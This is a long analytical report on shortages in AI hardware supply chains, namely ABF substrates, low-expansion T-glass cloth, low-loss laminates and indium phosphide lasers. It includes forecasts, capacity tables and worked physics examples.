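Forecasts are worse for 2027 than for 2026. In September, unnamed analysts in 三立新聞網's *載板產能告急 供應鏈13檔必收* expected a supply gap of more than 40 percent because of larger substrates, more layers and costlier materials. On 2 December, DIGITIMES's *關鍵材料短缺且設備交期拉長 高階ABF載板2027年缺口恐達4成* (2026) forecast a gap of up to 40 percent for high-end substrates. It estimated demand at 213,600 square metres, which would be about 21 million finished substrates of 100 by 100 millimetres. Makers would have to raise output by two thirds to close a gap of 40 percent of demand.

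The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts have only a handful of substrate makers to talk to and the September figure comes from an article that recommends 13 stocks. Orders may also include duplicates, as they did during the pandemic. But DIGITIMES underestimated AI demand when it forecast packaging capacity in 2025, so its figures are not always too alarming.

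Sources agree less about when the shortage will end. *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) forecasts pressure through 2028. In October, *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reported that the gap would probably widen in both 2027 and 2028. But *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* (张) forecasts that supply limits on AI hardware will ease substantially between 2027 and 2028 because of Nvidia's deals with its suppliers. Nvidia's supply could improve in that period while companies without such deals still face shortages.

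Counterpoint argues that this upswing will last longer than the previous one because businesses, not consumers, are driving it. By 2030 it expects AI-related products to account for more than half of the substrate market by value, and PCs for less than a fifth, down from more than half in the 2010s. That would protect makers from another slump in PC sales but leave them more exposed to a slump in AI spending. Long order books are not much reassurance, since Unimicron's reservations ran four years ahead in 2021, before the last slump. Customers have since begun to pay for much more of the new capacity themselves, which is a bigger change.

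### Customers pay for new lines

In April 2021, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the industry had under-invested and that AMD was funding substrate capacity reserved for its own use. Nvidia is now doing the same on a far larger scale. In October 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced prepayments to Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron, meant to raise their substrate capacity to 2.5 times its current level within three years.

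| Maker and site | Nvidia's contribution | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Ono (Japan) | Prepayment of several billion dollars | Three times the plant's current capacity, with the increase starting in early 2028 |
| Unimicron, Guangfu (Taiwan) | Prepayment | New capacity from the second quarter of 2027, in full use by mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sejong and Busan (South Korea) | Joint investment of undisclosed size | First deliveries in 2026, full-scale mass production from 2029 |

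The companies have confirmed these arrangements, and Nvidia's November agreement with Kinsus adds a fourth supplier. Samsung Electro-Mechanics can deliver early because it can use existing lines. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* (Nam, 2026) gives the 2029 date and reports that Nvidia is considering further funding for both Korean sites.

Reuters' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets $2.8 billion chip investment from Tesla, Nvidia, report says* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper's report that Tesla and Nvidia would invest 3.7 trillion won in new substrate lines. The companies had confirmed neither the amount nor Tesla's role, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (2026). A month earlier, Samsung Electro-Mechanics had announced a 4.27 trillion won expansion at Sejong, its largest investment ever in a single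 product. If both figures refer to the same lines, customers would be paying almost 90 percent of the cost.

*Semiconductors Stack* (2026), from the investor newsletter Second Order by TKN, reports industry talk that Intel, Nvidia and AMD have paid substrate makers in Taiwan more than NT$100 billion in deposits. These makers have announced NT$161.2 billion of new plants this year, so deposits of that size would cover more than 60 percent of the cost.

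Wang reports that even with this money on offer, makers are spreading capacity among customers including AMD, Intel and Broadcom, so that a drop in one company's orders would not leave a whole plant idle.

Nvidia's target also looks smaller after accounting for package size. Growth to 2.5 times in three years is about 36 percent a year, while TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 80 percent a year through 2027. In the worked example, moving to the larger accelerator takes 2.7 times as much factory time per good substrate. If Nvidia's substrates grew that much over the three years and yields did not improve, the added size and layers would use up the whole expansion, and the number of packages would fall slightly. The outlook is better if Nvidia's target counts finished substrates instead of area or factory time.

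### Materials or machines

Customers were willing to pay for factories, so the dispute in autumn 2026 was about what else limited substrate makers. Wu blamed equipment in a September analysis, while Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, was also worried about materials. AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026) reports that Unimicron and its customers had visited Japanese suppliers more than ten times to secure plans for more film, glass cloth and equipment.

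Kinsus took the opposite view from Wu at a circuit-board trade show in Taipei in October. According to Second Order by TKN, the company said its equipment risk was relatively controllable and the main danger was materials, above all the low-expansion glass cloth in the core. DIGITIMES's December forecast blamed both equipment and materials.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Materials limit how much existing lines can produce this quarter, while machines limit how many lines there will be in two or three years. With the 30-month wait that Chien described, a machine ordered in autumn 2026 will arrive in spring 2029. Companies are also at different stages of ordering. Kinsus plans to start production on its new capacity in the second half of 2027, so it has either already ordered the machines that take 30 months to arrive or does not need them. Kinsus also had a commercial reason to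 sound confident about equipment, since it was about to announce an expansion for Nvidia.

The forecasts for 2027 give some support to the view that equipment is the constraint. Even if film, glass cloth and laminate each fall 20 percent short, as Chien warned, the fixed-proportions rule means makers could still produce 80 percent of the substrates customers want. DIGITIMES expects them to produce as little as 60 percent of the high-end ones. If both forecasts are right and measure demand in the same way, something other than materials must account for the rest of the shortfall, and a lack of machines is the obvious candidate. Poor yields on the largest substrates could also contribute, because they waste both materials and machine time.

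New lines take about two years even when a company has the money and a site. Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans to start investing in its Sejong plant in September 2026 and begin mass production in September 2028 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $3.14 bil. for substrate plant in Sejong*). If materials are still short by then, some new lines will have to wait for them.

### Glass-core substrates

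Manufacturers are also trying to replace the resin-and-cloth core with glass. They currently stiffen larger substrates with multilayer cores, which need more low-expansion cloth and more drilling. A glass core is a single sheet that stays flat and rigid when hot, and manufacturers can choose a glass that expands almost as little as silicon, so a large package bends less. Glass is also smoother than resin and cloth, which makes finer wiring possible. SEMI (2026), the chip-equipment industry's trade association, lists larger packages, finer connections and better dimensional stability as possible benefits.

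A glass core would remove the need for woven cloth in the core, but the wiring on either side would still be made of copper and build-up film. It would therefore not relieve a shortage of film or of the machines that laminate, drill and plate it. If glass allows designers to make still larger packages, demand for the film and the machines will rise.

The main difficulties are making and filling the holes. An ordinary drill would crack the glass, so manufacturers weaken it with a laser and then etch the holes with acid. Copper does not stick well to smooth glass, and the holes are much deeper than they are wide, which makes them hard to fill without gaps. Copper also expands more than glass when heated, and the resulting stress can start cracks around a hole. Sawing the finished panel can leave small cracks at the edges that spread later.

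At the Taipei show, according to 三立新聞網, problems with drilling and copper plating had delayed qualification, and volume production of glass and ceramic cores was expected to build up gradually only from 2029. In SEMI's scenarios, first production could begin around 2028 in selected high-performance products, and the market would then grow by an average of 67.2 percent a year until 2040, or about 480-fold. At a steady rate, the market in 2030 would still be less than 1 percent of its 2040 size, so the new cores would arrive too late and in too small a volume to relieve the shortage forecast for 2027 and 2028.

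## Low-expansion glass cloth

Large accelerators will depend on T-glass until glass cores arrive. One Japanese company, Nitto Boseki (Nittobo), makes roughly 90 percent of it. Nittobo's cloth has been in short supply since 2025, and its next large expansion should begin supplying customers in July 2027.

### Why large packages warp

The solder between silicon and substrate hardens while both are hot. As the package cools, the substrate shrinks more than the silicon. If the two could slide freely, their edges would move apart by

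mismatch = ΔCTE × ΔT × half-length

Here ΔCTE is the difference between the two expansion coefficients and ΔT is the change in temperature. The half-length is the distance from the centre, where nothing moves, to the edge of the silicon.

In *Core Crack Mitigation in Semiconductor Substrates*, Kindaichi, Takahashi and colleagues simulated a silicon die 50 mm wide on a 120 mm substrate, with no stress at 190 °C. Cooling that package to 25 °C is a drop of 165 °C, and the die extends 25 mm from its centre to each edge. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree, according to Design007 Magazine, and Panasonic publishes expansion figures for its core laminates.

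| Core laminate | CTE (ppm per °C) | Mismatch at the silicon's edge (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, ordinary cloth | 8–10 | 21–29 |
| Improved, ordinary cloth | 7 | 17 |
| Improved, low-expansion cloth | 3–5 | 0–8 |

A finished substrate expands somewhat more than its core, because the copper and film on either side expand more than the core does. The mismatch also grows with the length of the silicon. In a CoWoS package, the silicon attached to the substrate is the interposer, and an interposer 80 mm long would make every mismatch in the table 60 percent larger.

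Ordinary electronic glass, called E-glass, expands by 5.4 parts per million per degree, according to a data sheet from the American fibre maker AGY (2021). T-glass expands by 2.8, almost the same as silicon, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). In the example above, the mismatch with silicon would be 10 micrometres for bare E-glass fibres and less than 1 for bare T-glass fibres. The resin around the fibres expands far more (Kindaichi and colleagues modelled values from 30 to 60), but the glass is much stiffer and limits the resin's expansion.

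In a real package, the silicon and substrate cannot slide past each other, so the whole package bends like the two-metal strip in a thermostat. If the curve is even, the bow, which is the height difference between centre and edge, grows with the square of the package's length. Doubling the length doubles the difference in expansion but quadruples the bow. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) sets the maximum tolerable warpage at 150 micrometres. A package that bows by 40 micrometres is within that limit, but one twice as long with the same curvature would bow by 160 micrometres and exceed it. Too much bow leaves some solder joints open and squashes others together.

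A low-expansion core has drawbacks. It moves much of the mismatch to the joints with the circuit board, which expands by 15 parts per million in an example from Panasonic Industry (2024). It also shrinks less than the build-up layers on its two faces, and the resulting stress can crack the core at its edges. Kindaichi and colleagues put test substrates through 500 cycles between baths at −65 and 120 °C. Cracks started about 42 percent less often in a core whose resin expanded equally in all directions than in one whose resin expanded more through its thickness. A core can therefore fail even when its cloth has the right expansion, which is one reason buyers test for so long.

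### From glass melt to cloth

T-glass belongs to a family of strong glasses that manufacturers first developed for military use in the 1960s. The family is called S-glass in the United States, R-glass in Europe and T-glass in Japan, according to CompositesWorld. The difficulty is turning low-expansion glass into fine, flawless yarn in large quantities. Low expansion alone is not hard to achieve, since AGY's S-2 glass expands by only 1.6 parts per million, less than T-glass.

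The minerals melt in a firebrick furnace, and the melt flows onto platinum-rhodium plates with 1,000 to 4,000 nozzles each. Machines pull the glass through the nozzles into filaments, cool them quickly and coat them with size, a water-based protective layer. Composites Manufacturing's *The Making of Glass Fiber* gives a typical filament diameter of 6 to 32 micrometres, and thin electronic cloth needs filaments at the fine end of that range or below it. The maker then twists the filaments into yarn, weaves the yarn, burns off the size and applies a silane coating that bonds the glass to resin.

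The recipe makes the filaments hard to draw. In *Glass Fiber*, a patent application for Nittobo, Nonaka, Kanno and Inaba (2013) explain that the melt must be cool enough to have the right viscosity but hot enough not to crystallise. For S-glass the gap between those two temperatures is narrow, and a slight drop in temperature can start forming crystals that clog the nozzles and break the yarn. The recipe in the application adds calcium oxide and typically widens the gap to 40 degrees or more, which is still a small margin for a melt at about 1,350 °C.

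Weaving the cloth without defects is also difficult. A broken filament leaves a bump in cloth a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and a bubble drawn out into a hollow filament can later let copper spread between two drilled holes and short them. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) lists the barriers for newcomers as the glass recipe, melting and drawing, ultra-thin weaving, and customer certification.

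Yarn-making seems to be the slowest of these steps to expand. Sean (2026), in *What Does Nittobo Do?*, identifies new yarn furnaces as the bottleneck. Nittobo's decisions suggest the same, since it is outsourcing some of its weaving to another company while building more melting furnaces itself.

An earlier expansion shows how long furnaces take to build. In March 2019, Nittobo approved new plants in Fukushima and Taiwan. Its announcement that December said the Fukushima plant would open about a year and a half after approval and the Taiwan plant after two and a half years, while furnaces inside existing factories would start up in under a year. Together, the plants and furnaces would raise capacity for special glass by about 70 percent by autumn 2021. Demand for PCs fell soon afterwards, and Nittobo's net profit dropped by more than half in the year to March 2023. The group also sells insulation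 and medical tests, so cloth may not explain the whole fall, but a drop so soon after the expansion is unlikely to have encouraged Nittobo to expand early again.

Qualification is slow because each company between the cloth maker and the finished chip has to test the result. The cloth maker sells to a laminate maker, which sells to a substrate maker, which supplies the packaging company and the chip designer. Even Nittobo needs years to qualify a new cloth. In February 2026, laminate makers were evaluating samples of its next cloth, which expands by 2.0 parts per million, but the company did not plan to launch it before 2028. Glass that expands less than silicon is useful because it offsets some of the expansion of the resin and copper.

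### The shortage and Nittobo's expansion

In November 2025, Taiwan's substrate makers expected T-glass supply to fall 10 to 20 percent short of demand in 2026, DIGITIMES reported. By June 2026, Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expected the shortage to last through 2027. Unimicron's chairman later warned of a 20 percent gap that year.

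Nittobo decided to expand before most of these warnings. In August 2025, Japan's economy ministry approved a subsidy of up to ¥2.4 billion for a ¥7.2 billion project in Fukushima that would triple capacity for the low-expansion cloth used with leading-edge logic chips. A month later, Wang and Strom's *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027* put the company's planned investment at ¥15 billion.

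Nittobo's T-glass capacity should reach three times its March 2026 level by March 2029, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. The promise to triple capacity "by 2027" was easy to misread, because July 2027 is when the Fukushima plant begins to supply cloth. The company's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough." Li (2026) reports in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* that the company added another ¥20 billion in November 2026. The new target is 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, which ends in March 2030.

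That works out to about 38 percent a year, close to the rate Nvidia is paying its substrate suppliers to reach and less than half the rate at which TSMC is expanding CoWoS. The increase also comes late, since TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) forecast no new capacity from Nittobo before mid-2027.

Nittobo can afford to expand. The extra ¥20 billion is about $127 million, the price of some 3,700 H100s. The company has raised its planned capital spending for the four years to March 2028 from about ¥80 billion to ¥120 billion, roughly one year's sales for the whole group, according to its annual securities report (2026). Its electronic materials business earned an operating margin of 39 percent in the year to March 2026. The risk is that demand will fall again after the company expands, and the same report warns that demand for this yarn and cloth can swing widely.

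Nittobo has also declined to charge as much as it could. In August 2026 it said it had largely completed its planned T-glass price increases and was preparing no more, though high energy costs might change that. TrendForce cites a report that the company wants stable prices to support its expansion and strengthen its market position. This makes sense for a supplier that expects rivals to catch up, because very high prices would help those rivals pay for factories. But when prices do not rise enough to balance supply and demand, buyers have to compete for allocations. An executive at a circuit-board maker told Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026.

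### Phones and memory go short

With no new capacity before mid-2027, AI buyers could get more cloth only if others got less. The shortage has affected makers of BT substrates most. These thin boards, whose core is a resin called bismaleimide triazine, carry memory chips and many of the chips in phones. A phone has no room for a thick, stiff board, so the substrate stays flat only if the thin cloth inside it expands very little. Phone makers were moving from E-glass to T-glass just as AI demand began rising quickly. Tom's Hardware, citing the bank JPMorgan, reports that Nittobo had given priority to thick cloth for AI and then faced fast-growing demand for ultra-thin cloth as well.

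According to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Nittobo*, an archive of its coverage, the glass shortage affected makers of BT substrates for memory, including Kinsus, in December 2025. A month later, DIGITIMES described the shortage as spreading through the memory and advanced packaging markets. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate with Nittobo. Another Japanese company, Unitika, also supplies ultra-thin low-expansion cloth for phones but is a much smaller source.

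Using glass cloth for accelerators instead of memory substrates can also tighten the supply of other parts for AI servers. The HBM beside an accelerator sits on the interposer and needs no BT substrate, but the ordinary memory and flash storage elsewhere in the server often need one.

### Low-loss cloth and laminates

AI servers also need a different special glass for their circuit boards, where the problem is signal loss rather than warping. A fast signal in a copper trace loses energy to the insulation around it. The loss in decibels per centimetre is roughly

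0.91 × frequency in GHz × √Dk × Df

where Dk, the dielectric constant, measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field and Df, the dissipation factor, measures how much of the energy turns into heat. Panasonic's improved core with ordinary cloth, which is not a low-loss product, has a Dk of 4.6 and a Df of 0.015 at 1 GHz. If those values held at 28 GHz, a frequency that current server links use, a 25-centimetre trace would lose about 20 decibels and less than 1 percent of the signal's power would arrive. With a tenth of the Df, more than 60 percent would.

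Resin and glass both contribute to the loss, so board makers have to improve both. Nittobo calls its low-loss glass NE and the second generation NER, a type that trade reports often call low-Dk2. Nittobo has 60 to 70 percent of the NER market, so supply is less concentrated than for T-glass. Asahi Kasei is the other leading maker of low-loss cloth. The next step is quartz, which loses even less energy but is hard and difficult to process. Asahi Kasei and Shin-Etsu Chemical are preparing to mass-produce quartz cloth.

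Nvidia's Rubin generation raises demand for both kinds of cloth. Its package substrates are larger and have more layers than the previous generation's. Its racks also replace many internal cables with large circuit boards called midplanes and backplanes, which TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* identifies as another source of demand.

Low-loss cloth goes into copper-clad laminate. The laminate maker soaks the cloth in resin, partly hardens the resin to make sheets called prepreg, and presses the sheets together with copper foil. Makers have moved capacity towards the grades AI servers need, and Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026) reports that this leaves less supply for industrial and automotive buyers.

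By August 2026 the shortage had reached FR-4, the standard laminate in everyday electronics. Evertiq's *PCB material shortage spreads to standard FR-4 as structural shift deepens* (2026) reported a warning from Confidee, a Norwegian board supplier, that conditions would not ease in 2026 or into 2027. The Chinese laminate maker Kingboard then raised prices by 10 percent for FR-4 and prepreg with thick cloth, and by 20 percent for prepreg with thin cloth, according to Wang (2026) in *Kingboard Laminates raises prices again as CCL shortages deepen*. Prices kept rising every month through the autumn, and in late November Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026) still identified glass cloth as the bottleneck.

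Ordinary cloth should be the easiest of the three to expand. In March 2026, China Jushi opened a plant that can make 390 million metres of electronic cloth a year. Yicai's *China Jushi to Invest USD653 Million in Expanding PCB Raw Materials Output* (2026) reports that the company announced a second line two months later, for another 320 million. The added output would mainly help buyers of standard boards.

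### Second sources

The most advanced arrangement for extra T-glass still depends on Nittobo. Nan Ya Plastics, a Taiwanese company with one of the world's largest cloth-weaving operations, expects to weave 20 percent of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce. In return, it gets a long-term supply of NER yarn for its own laminates. The agreement adds looms but no T-glass furnaces, so it cannot relieve a shortage of yarn. It also gives Nan Ya, a potential rival, experience handling the material.

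Taiwan Glass makes its own low-expansion cloth. In June 2026 its chairman, Lin Bo-feng, announced another NT$2 billion investment in low-expansion and low-loss products and said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2027 (Central News Agency, *Taiwan Glass to Expand High-End Fiberglass Fabric Capacity*, 2026). Fulltech, a smaller Taiwanese maker, is concentrating on low-loss cloth and has begun certification of a quartz product (Wang, *Fulltech sees low DK2 shipments rising, starts M9 quartz cloth certification*, 2026). Asahi Kasei announced in April 2026 that it would compete with Nittobo in cloth for AI chips. In the United States, AGY sells a low-expansion yarn for chip substrates.

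Few of these companies could replace Nittobo soon. In January 2026, CENS judged that only Nittobo combined scale, process control and certification for the most demanding cloth. By August, DIGITIMES saw a second group of suppliers forming but cautioned that their new capacity would not count as real supply until yields improved and customers approved the product. Newcomers are more likely to start with less demanding uses. If phone or memory makers qualify another company's cloth first, that would free some of Nittobo's cloth for accelerators.

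### Whether accelerators shipped late

No chip designer appears to have said publicly that a shortage of glass cloth delayed an AI accelerator or kept it from shipping. TrendForce called the cloth "a critical bottleneck affecting the lead times and costs" of AI servers, but this is a general judgement that doesn't identify a particular delay. The estimated supply gap of 10 to 20 percent for 2026 doesn't identify one either, because it covers all T-glass and AI buyers had priority.

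The growth of packaging also suggests that substrate makers got most of the cloth they needed for accelerators in 2026. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was on course to nearly double that year, and its customers would have had little use for the extra packages without substrates to put them on. A cloth shortage may still have reduced accelerator output somewhat without being identified as the cause. A substrate maker that ran out of cloth would deliver fewer substrates, and its customers would probably call the problem a substrate shortage.

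The risk is greater in 2027. Each time AI buyers take cloth that would otherwise have gone into phones and memory, there is less left to take, and chip packages are still growing. Nittobo's new plant will not add supply in the first half of the year, and its output will take time to build up after July.

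## Indium phosphide for lasers

Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data. Over distances too long for copper cables, the data travels as light, mostly from lasers made on indium phosphide (InP). Makers of these lasers have had more orders than they can fill since 2025. China has also required licences for InP exports since February 2025, so supply depends partly on Chinese export policy.

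### Why silicon cannot provide the light

Electrons in a semiconductor occupy bands of energy. A laser pushes electrons into the upper band, and each can then fall to the lower band and emit a photon. The gap between the bands, called the bandgap, sets the photon's energy. A photon has very little momentum, so an electron can easily emit one only if its own momentum is about the same before and after the fall.

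Indium phosphide meets this condition because the bottom of its upper band and the top of its lower band lie at the same momentum, which physicists call a direct bandgap. Silicon has an indirect bandgap. Its two points lie at different momenta, so an electron can emit a photon only if a crystal vibration makes up the difference at the same moment. This happens so rarely that nearly all the electrons lose their energy as heat first. Silicon can still guide, split and modulate light, as Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* explains, so Nvidia and Broadcom build optical chips from silicon and add an indium phosphide laser to supply the light.

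The bandgap of InP is about 1.34 electronvolts (eV). The matching wavelength is

wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1,240 / energy in eV

or about 925 nanometres. Fibre carries longer wavelengths better, and many data-centre links use about 1,310, which corresponds to 0.95 eV. The light therefore comes from thin layers of related alloys that laser makers grow on the InP, with gallium, arsenic or aluminium added to narrow the gap. InP is a good base for these layers because its atoms have almost the same spacing as theirs, which keeps defects rare, and because it is transparent to the light they emit.

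### From zinc ore to transceiver

Refiners recover indium as a by-product of zinc, whose ores contain at most about 100 parts per million of indium. Indium output therefore depends on demand for zinc. Crangle (2026), in *Indium*, a US Geological Survey summary, estimates that refineries worldwide produced 1,100 tonnes in 2025, including 760 in China and 180 in South Korea.

TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* lists limited indium among the causes of the laser shortage, but lasers need little of it. A 4-inch wafer 0.6 millimetres thick contains about 18 grams of indium. According to MMTA, a trade association for minor metals, indium cost $530 to $630 per kilogram in Rotterdam at the end of January 2026, up from about $390 one month earlier. At the higher price, the indium in a wafer was worth about $10. A million such wafers would contain less than 2 percent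 of a year's indium output. Growing and slicing the crystals wastes additional indium, but most of the metal goes into coatings for display screens, and laser makers could easily outbid the screen makers.

Turning the metal into a good crystal is much harder. Crystal growers react indium with phosphorus and melt the product at about 1,060 °C in a sealed vessel under high pressure, because the phosphorus would otherwise boil off. The melt then solidifies slowly from a small seed crystal. Uneven cooling strains the crystal and creates defects that can ruin a laser, and the risk grows with the crystal's diameter. TrendForce reports that improving yields on large crystals takes years.

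The established makers of InP wafers are Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals in Japan and AXT, an American company whose plants are in China. AXT planned to double its capacity during 2026 and did so by August, helped by an empty building it already owned in Beijing. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) puts the cost of that expansion at $30–40 million. AXT plans to double capacity again in 2027, for about $100 million. Its chief executive, Morris Young, cited an industry expectation that the market for these wafers would grow four- to sixfold in three to five years, which implies annual growth of between 32 and 82 percent.

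The next step is epitaxy, in which machines pass gases over a hot wafer to deposit the crystalline layers, some only a few nanometres thick. Laser makers usually do this themselves. But many now outsource some of it to specialists such as IntelliEPI and VPEC to free their own machines for lasers, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025).

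Laser makers then etch the wafer, add metal contacts, cut it into tens of thousands of chips and run the chips hot to find those that would fail early. The American companies Lumentum and Coherent make most of the high-speed lasers for data centres. Lumentum announced its fifth InP fab in March 2026. The building is a converted chip plant in North Carolina, but Lumentum still doesn't expect output to ramp up until around 2028.

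Transceiver makers combine the lasers with light detectors and electronics. Chinese companies, led by Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, have two thirds of this market. Assembly seems to be the quickest step to expand. In December 2025, TrendForce forecast that shipments of transceivers running at 800 gigabits per second (800G) or more would rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. It saw the supply of lasers as the obstacle.

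### Two kinds of laser and how many each design needs

A transceiver splits its traffic into lanes, each with its own stream of light. In one common design, every lane has an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a laser and a modulator on one chip. The modulator is a short section that absorbs more or less light as the voltage across it changes. At 100 gigabits per second, it has to change the brightness about 50 billion times a second. Few companies can make such a chip. TrendForce names Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Broadcom.

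The other design uses a continuous-wave (CW) laser, which shines steadily into a silicon chip. The chip splits the light among several lanes and modulates each one separately. A CW laser is simpler, so more companies can make it, but it has to be more powerful because each lane gets only a fraction of its light.

TrendForce's shipment figures give a rough estimate of laser demand under each design. An 800G transceiver usually has eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second, but newer ones have four lanes of 200. The estimate assumes one EML per lane, or one CW laser for every four lanes, and treats every transceiver as an 800G model.

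| Design | Lanes | Lasers per module | Lasers in 2025 | Lasers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EML, 100G lanes | 8 | 8 | 192 million | 504 million |
| EML, 200G lanes | 4 | 4 | 96 million | 252 million |
| CW, 100G lanes | 8 | 2 | 48 million | 126 million |

The real total lies between these rows. Faster 1.6-terabit modules raise the indium phosphide count because they need eight lanes even at 200 gigabits each, while some short links lower it by using gallium arsenide lasers instead. The table is still consistent with a remark by Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, that Nvidia and the large cloud companies now want hundreds of millions of lasers, where telecom customers used to buy hundreds.

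Module design matters more than a year of factory expansion. If every module had used eight EMLs in 2025 and two CW lasers in 2026, the number of lasers would have fallen by a third even though module shipments grew 2.6-fold. InP use would have fallen by less, because high-power CW chips are larger than EMLs and many detectors are also made from InP wafers.

A partial switch from EMLs to CW lasers could have been enough. If all the 2025 modules used eight EMLs and EML output then grew by 75 percent, to 336 million, that output would supply 42 million modules in 2026. The other 21 million modules would need only 42 million CW lasers.

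Nvidia reserved a large part of the world's capacity to make electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs) for conventional transceivers, because its own co-packaged optics were progressing more slowly than planned. According to TrendForce, by December 2025 this had pushed waiting times for EMLs beyond 2027, and cloud companies were turning to continuous-wave (CW) lasers instead. CW lasers were also becoming scarce, because equipment took a long time to arrive and the cutting and ageing tests needed a lot of labour.

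### How large the shortage is

In May 2026 Hurlston told analysts that Lumentum's supply of EMLs was more than 30 percent below demand, compared with a shortfall of 25 to 30 percent a quarter earlier. The company expected to raise output by 50 percent over the year to December. A supplier that meets 70 percent of demand and raises output by 50 percent can close the gap only if demand grows by no more than 5 percent over the same period.

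Hurlston is a seller who benefits from talk of scarcity, and the orders behind the figure may include duplicates. The research firm LightCounting, cited by Tom's Hardware, gave a somewhat smaller figure in April. It estimated that demand for transceivers was about 30 percent above supply, so supply was about 23 percent below demand.

Lumentum's sales show that customers were getting many more parts, or paying more for them, while the gap was supposedly widening.

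| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $808 million | 90% |
| June 2026 | $1,006 million | 109% |
| September 2026 | $1,263 million | 136.5% |

The June figure comes from Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* and the September one from SmartArena's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026). Revenue also includes complete transceivers and optical switches, so it only roughly indicates laser output. Shipments of pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long fibre links, rose more than 80 percent, and Hurlston said these were even scarcer than EMLs.

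Higher prices or a shift toward higher-value products must account for some of the growth. 鲍 reports in *Lumentum电话会* that Lumentum's gross margin reached 50.4 percent in the June quarter, a level the company had not expected to reach until its revenue was twice as high.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reported that Lumentum's capacity was effectively sold out and that one recent order carried more than $5 billion in purchase commitments. Customers have therefore committed money to their orders, but none of this proves that demand exceeded supply by the amount Hurlston gave.

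LightCounting expected the shortage to be over by the end of 2026, while TrendForce cites analysts who expect it to last beyond 2027. AXT was still rationing wafers to all its customers in November, which favours the later forecast.

### Nvidia's investments and larger wafers

In March 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in return for access to future capacity, and it also committed to buy their products. The investments are large for the recipients, with Lumentum's equal to about two thirds of its revenue for the year to June, but together they are less than 1 percent of the $540 billion that Nvidia has committed to suppliers and customers. Hurlston still doubted that the money would be enough: "Between the two of us, I don't think we can service the demand."

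Larger wafers are the quickest way to get more lasers from a fab. Much of the industry still uses 3-inch wafers, and Coherent is moving to 6-inch ones. The table assumes that the outer 3 millimetres of each wafer are unusable and that each laser occupies 0.15 square millimetres, an invented but plausible size.

| Wafer | Usable area (mm²) | Laser chips | Compared with 3-inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch (76 mm) | 3,850 | 25,700 | 1 |
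| 4-inch (100 mm) | 6,940 | 46,300 | 1.8 times |
| 6-inch (150 mm) | 16,290 | 108,600 | 4.2 times |

Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, has said the 6-inch line produces more than four times as many devices as the 3-inch line, about what the larger wafer area alone would give. He also reported better yields. If the share of good chips rose from 50 to 60 percent, for example, a 6-inch wafer would provide about five times as many working lasers. Coherent says the cost is less than half that of the 3-inch line. If that is the cost per device, processing a 6-inch wafer costs at most about twice as much as processing a 3-inch one.

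Coherent expected the change to help double its capacity by the end of June 2026, a quarter ahead of plan, and to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Expanding this way is much faster than building a new fab because the 6-inch line is already in production.

Larger indium phosphide (InP) wafers mostly benefit the laser factory. Each laser still needs the same area of InP, so larger wafers do little to reduce the amount of crystal that growers must supply. They also require crystals that are harder to grow. Yunnan Germanium is the only company in China that mass-produces 6-inch InP wafers, according to TrendForce. AXT's 6-inch lines were only moving to pilot production in November 2026.

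### China's export licences

On 4 February 2025 China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 10, which took effect the same day and requires exporters to get a licence for certain products containing tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum or indium. SMM's *Export Controls Imposed on Tungsten, Tellurium, Bismuth, Molybdenum, and Indium-Related Items* (2025) gives the text in English. The indium items are indium phosphide, trimethylindium, triethylindium and the technology for making them. Trimethylindium is a common source of indium in epitaxy, so the rule affects laser makers at two steps.

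Crangle, Tom's Hardware and others say that the controls also cover indium metal, but the announcement does not list it. Chinese exports of the metal still fell by 72 percent between September 2024 and September 2025, which the announcement alone does not explain.

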